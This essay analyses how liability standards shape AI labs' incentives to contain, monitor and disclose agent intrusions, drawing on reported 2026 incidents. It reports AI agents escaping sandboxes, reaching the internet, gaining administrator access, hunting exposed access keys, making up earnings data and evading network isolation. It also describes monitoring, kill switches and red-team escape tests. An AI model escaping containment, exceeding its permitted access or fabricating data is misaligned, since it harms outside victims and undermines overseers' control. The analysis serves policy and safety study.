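The result under recklessness depends partly on which levels a court considers a gross deviation from acceptable conduct. Suppose only A qualifies. A lab that knows about the risk will spend $1 million to avoid liability and stop at B, although another $1.5 million would save outsiders $2 million. But recklessness also requires that the lab was aware of the risk. If its staff never try to break out of their own sandbox, they may not realize that it fails one year in five, in which case A costs the lab nothing. So a lab can avoid liability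 for recklessness by buying better containment or, for less money, by not testing the containment it has. The doctrine of willful blindness rules out the second option only if the staff already believe that the sandbox probably leaks.

Ignorance doesn't protect the lab under negligence, because a careful lab would have found out. Choosing B over C would save the lab $1.5 million on containment, but it would expect to pay $3.2 million in damages, so it chooses C. The lab also chooses C under strict liability, because it bears every cost that society does. The only difference at C is that the lab bears the remaining $1.2 million a year under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence.

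### When victims can't identify the intruder

If victims can trace only half of all intrusions to the lab, then under strict liability B costs the lab $2.6 million a year and C costs $3.1 million, so the lab drops to B. Under negligence, B also costs $2.6 million, but C still costs only $2.5 million, so the lab stays at C. The results differ because moving from B to C removes all of the lab's liability under negligence but only part of it under strict liability.

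The lab stays at C under strict liability only if victims can trace at least 75% of intrusions, and under negligence only if they can trace at least about 47%. If they can trace fewer than 21%, the lab chooses A under either standard.

The advantage of negligence also depends on how courts treat causation. Of every eight intrusions at level B, three would have happened at level C too. If a court excuses the lab for those three and victims can trace half of the intrusions, B costs the lab only $2 million a year, so the lab chooses B after all.

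The usual remedy for poor tracing is a larger sanction. If half of the victims identify the lab and it pays $80 million each time they do, its expected cost is the same as if it paid $40 million every time. Strict liability then leads to C again. Federal criminal law already allows a fine of up to twice the victims' loss. Civil damages normally only compensate the victim, and punitive damages usually require malice or at least conscious disregard of a risk. A legislature that chose civil strict liability would therefore have to write the larger sanction into the statute.

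### What the example leaves out

The example holds the amount of testing fixed. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a negligence rule can make people take care but gives them no reason to do a risky activity less often. A careful driver doesn't pay for the accidents he still causes, so he has no legal reason to drive less. A lab at level C pays $2.5 million for a year of testing, which still causes $1.2 million in expected harm to others. If the tests are worth $3 million to the lab, it will run them under negligence even though they cost society $3.7 million, but it would cancel them under strict liability.

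That is a good argument for strict liability only if nobody else benefits from the tests. If they are worth another $1 million to other developers and the public, their total value is $4 million, and canceling them is a mistake. A government that preferred strict liability could pay for part of the testing.

Courts also make mistakes about due care. If a court wrongly sets the standard at B, the lab will stop there. If it wrongly demands D, the lab will stay at C and pay damages, because $3.7 million is less than $5 million. The second mistake does little harm in a civil case, but a manager can't pay damages in place of a criminal conviction. Strict liability avoids both mistakes because the court only has to measure the harm from the intrusion, though that can be hard when the agent copied private code and damaged nothing.

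Some harms are larger than the lab's assets. A lab that has only $20 million behaves as if victims could trace only half of its intrusions, because it can never pay more than half of the $40 million. Doubling the sanction doesn't help, since the lab can't pay the extra. OpenAI told Australia's parliament how much it spends looking for past misconduct by its models, and $40 million would cover about 80 days of that spending. Its assets would limit what it could pay only after a much greater disaster.

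Whether insurance encourages containment depends on how the insurer sets premiums. If it charges every lab the same premium, an insured lab might as well choose A. If it inspects the lab and charges $3.2 million at B but $1.2 million at C, the lab has the same reason to choose C as an uninsured lab would have under strict liability. Compulsory insurance would also give a lab with few assets a reason to be careful. Policies generally don't cover deliberate wrongdoing, and many states won't let them cover criminal fines.

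Finally, the example treats the lab as one person. A manager who skips a precaution may get credit for an early launch and leave the company before anyone discovers the intrusion. Personal liability would make him more careful, but the company pays for containment. If any intrusion could send him to prison, he would choose D or cancel the test. D would cost society $2.1 million a year more than C. If he is personally liable only for recklessness, a manager at C has little to fear, but he has a reason not to ask his engineers about risks.

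### Whether a lab wants to know

A lab largely controls the chance of an intrusion being traced, which the analysis so far has treated as fixed. Outsiders may see only an unknown intruder, while the lab has transcripts of everything its agents did.

Jennifer Arlen, a law professor, explained in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) why a company may monitor its employees less if it is liable for each of their crimes however hard it tried to prevent them, as under respondeat superior. Closer monitoring deters some employees from breaking the law, because they are more likely to be caught, but it also uncovers offenses that the authorities would have missed. It can therefore increase the total the company pays in fines, and raising the fine can discourage monitoring further.

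Fines don't deter an AI agent, but a lab that reads the agent's transcripts can stop a run early and warn the victim. Suppose the invented lab is at level C, under strict liability, and victims can trace half of its intrusions. For $100,000 a year, it can review all transcripts promptly. This reduces the average harm from $40 million to $32 million and saves outsiders $240,000 a year, for a net gain to society of $140,000. Assume also that anything the lab finds becomes public. The table gives the lab's expected cost per year, including the review but excluding the $2.5 million for containment.

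| What the lab pays after an intrusion | Without the review | With the review |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | $0.60 million | $1.06 million |
| Twice the harm | $1.20 million | $2.02 million |
| The harm if it reports the intrusion, twice the harm if it doesn't | $1.20 million | $1.06 million |

In the first row, the lab would lose $460,000 a year by reviewing the transcripts, so it won't do this useful work. Doubling the sanction increases that loss to $820,000. The same doubling restored the incentive to choose C over B, so a legislature that considered only containment would double the sanction and make labs less willing to look for intrusions. In the last row, the lab gains $140,000 by reviewing and reporting, the same amount society gains.

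A recklessness standard gives labs another reason not to look for escapes. A lab at level A pays nothing if it is unaware of the risk. But once its staff have read about one escape, they have the awareness that a prosecutor would need to prove if another occurred. The lab must then spend $1 million on level B or risk paying for the harm.

Negligence gives a lab less reason than strict liability does to avoid looking for containment failures. A lab that has taken due care isn't liable for what it finds, and a court can treat failing to look as a breach in itself. But a lab that doubts that a court would find it careful has the same reason to avoid looking as it would under strict liability.

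Under a purpose standard, a lab takes on almost no legal risk by checking whether its agents have broken into other systems. Discovering in August an intrusion that began in June can't prove that anyone intended it in June, although staff who then let it continue would risk liability.

### Reduced penalties and reporting duties

Federal sentencing rules already reward companies that report their own crimes. A judge multiplies a base fine by a multiplier that depends on the company's culpability score. A company with the starting score pays one to two times the base fine. If it promptly reports the offense before discovery is imminent, cooperates and accepts responsibility, the multiplier falls to between 0.05 and 0.2.

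That discount is far larger than the invented lab needs. If the lab reported every intrusion and paid only a tenth of the harm, level A would cost it $0.8 million a year and level B about $1.3 million, so it would choose A. A convicted company must usually also compensate its victims, which preserves much of its reason to prevent the harm. A law that also exempted reporting companies from compensation would badly weaken containment.

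The same risk applies to full immunity in exchange for disclosure, one of the approaches that Americans for Responsible Innovation describe. Another of those approaches is a no-fault scheme that compensates victims without deciding who was to blame. Under this scheme, a lab could admit an intrusion without conceding fault. But if every lab contributed the same amount, none would save money by being careful, so contributions would have to depend on each lab's containment or past intrusions.

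Even a well-chosen discount may not persuade a lab to report an intrusion. If the hypothetical lab discovers an intrusion that cost $32 million and reports it, it pays $32 million. If it keeps quiet, it has an even chance of paying $64 million, so its expected cost is also $32 million. To make reporting the less expensive choice, the penalty for hiding an intrusion has to be more than double what the intrusion cost, or the law has to punish the concealment separately.

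American law on oil spills requires the person in charge of a ship or facility to report a spill immediately, and failing to do so is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. In return, prosecutors can't use the report against that individual in a criminal case, except one about lying. They can still use it against the company. A similar rule would suit AI labs, because managers, unlike the company, have a right to refuse to incriminate themselves, and a manager who feared prosecution would want his own lawyer before signing anything.

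The duty to report an oil spill begins when someone knows about it, and oil is easy to see. An agent's intrusion may be recorded in just one transcript among millions. If a reporting law covered only the intrusions a lab had discovered, the lab would have another reason not to look, so the law would also have to require a reasonable search. California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. But its definition of such an incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophic risk, so it probably leaves out most of the 2026 intrusions.

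### How the 2026 intrusions came to light

The public evidence suggests that victims can trace far fewer than half of these intrusions without help. Nobody can count the intrusions that labs haven't disclosed, but Hugging Face, the Australian government and the victims that Anthropic could reach all learned whose agents had got in when the lab responsible told them. If victims could trace fewer than 21% of the invented lab's intrusions by themselves, the lab would choose no containment even under strict liability.

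The labs went public, although Arlen's theory might suggest they would keep quiet. OpenAI had some reason to expect discovery, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to law enforcement. Anthropic is the better counterexample because it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure, even though nobody outside the company was looking for its intrusions.

The law's leniency may help explain this. A lab that never intended a break-in could admit one with little fear of conviction under the CFAA. If Anthropic had been strictly liable for every intrusion it found, its lawyers might well have advised a slower or narrower search. But the same leniency gave the labs little legal reason to prevent the intrusions, so leniency isn't necessarily the right policy.

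Disclosure has also increased OpenAI's legal exposure. California's complaint uses OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September that one cause of the incidents was that it had previously lacked sufficient security controls to catch them. Courts generally admit a company's own statements about its earlier failings, so a plaintiff suing for negligence could quote this one. Other labs and their lawyers can read it too, which may make them less willing to disclose their own incidents.

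OpenAI has nevertheless made disclosure routine. On September 16 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on its models' behavior. In one case, a model searched public code repositories for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts, and then made up earnings data when it couldn't get the real figures. Any employee may now flag a suspected case for review. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve.

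Fried and Sabin report that complex cases involving outsiders generally go on a slower track with no fixed deadline, and that legal obligations can delay the details further. Delay can be reasonable, since publishing a victim's unrepaired flaw could invite more attacks. But cases with outside victims are also the ones that could lead to a lawsuit, so the voluntary process is fastest when the lab has the least to lose. A legal deadline for privately notifying victims would therefore be most useful in the slower cases.

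Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry has no framework with explicit disclosure standards. An employee who thinks the company should publish a case can appeal to senior leadership. The company still makes the final decision, and new management could weaken the process without breaking any law.

### Writing down safeguard decisions

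Cohen and colleagues' advice to document every safeguard decision responds to the threat of a recklessness claim, and its value depends on the standard. Under purpose or knowledge, the invented lab gains little from keeping a record, because it isn't liable anyway. Under strict liability, a record can't defeat the claim, though it may still help the lab improve its sandbox. Under negligence, a lab at level C can use the record to show that it took due care, and a lab at level A can't improve its position by keeping no record.

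Under recklessness, a lab at B or C wants a good record of its risk assessment, because it shows that someone considered the risk and chose a defensible precaution. A lab at A would rather have no record, because an honest assessment would state that the sandbox fails one year in five, and the manager's signature would prove that he knew it. If the lab has to write the assessment, it will probably pay for B to avoid creating that evidence. If the assessment is optional, the most careless labs are the least likely to write one.

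This is a strong reason to make documentation compulsory under a recklessness standard. OpenAI proposes a partial version of this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28. It argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in other safety-critical industries, though OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

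A record also has to reach the people who need it. A lab worried about lawsuits may send its risk assessments through its lawyers so it can claim they are confidential legal advice. To protect that claim, the lawyers will want few people to see the assessments. The engineer whose test environment has an outside link might then never learn that the model had escaped before.

OpenAI's new procedures may unintentionally make a recklessness case against its managers easier to prove. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the clearer rules the company wrote after the break-in about which teams must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules are sensible, but they would also identify who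 restarted a test and which alerts had reached that person. Public accounts of July 7 lack this evidence. The law should give labs credit for organizing themselves well, so that they don't regret doing so.

### What OpenAI changed without a conviction

OpenAI made expensive changes within months of the break-in, before any court had found it liable. The company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and was holding back its largest planned training run. It also began requiring automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for the new safeguards at 20%.

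In October, OpenAI stopped letting frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, gives the fullest account of the new system, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarizes it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, a sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system alerts the security team and stops the job. A central control can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function.

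OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how these agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Under a recklessness standard, the dangers found this way become risks the company knows about. OpenAI ran the tests anyway and published some of the results, so fear of knowing too much evidently did not stop it.

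These measures look like the invented lab's level D. If fear of sanctions were OpenAI's only motive, a purpose standard should have led it to A. But an intrusion also hurts the lab through repairs, delays and departing customers. Even if the invented lab were never liable, it would choose B if it expected these losses to exceed about $8.3 million per intrusion, C above $30 million, and D above $250 million. OpenAI could plausibly fear a loss that large, since its agents had also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

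OpenAI had other reasons too. SecurityWeek links the delays partly to internal tests showing that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety policy. State attorneys general were demanding answers by late August. An investigation can be expensive even if it ends without a penalty, so the prospect of liability may have had some effect before any court ruled.

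Self-interest gave OpenAI much less reason to take precautions before the break-in. OpenAI already monitored its models' reasoning elsewhere, but not during the hacking tests. A negligence or strict liability rule that covered the victim's financial losses would have given it a reason to add that monitoring in June, before bad publicity did in July.

The first serious test of the changes came on September 20, before the company had finished them. A model in training used a badly configured address-lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. That was a great improvement on July, when agents had been on the internet for eleven days before an alert led OpenAI to them, but it is still a long time for an agent to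 have outside access. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent layers of blocking.

The strictest measures apply only to research. When employees start using a new model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's messaging system and source code. At that stage OpenAI relies more on the model's good behavior, on classifiers and on monitoring. An offline training cluster would therefore not have kept an internal research assistant away from the Australian statistics portal, so a court assessing due care would have to examine each stage separately.

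OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, calls on governments to make developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users secure the systems they control. The proposal is in the company's interest, since a lab that spends 20% more on computing is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. It also reasonably addresses the main weakness of voluntary containment, which is that a lab with less to lose from an intrusion, or less fear of being found out, will spend less on it. "Secure" would still need a definition, and a court that held every lab to OpenAI's present precautions could be demanding level D when level C would be enough.
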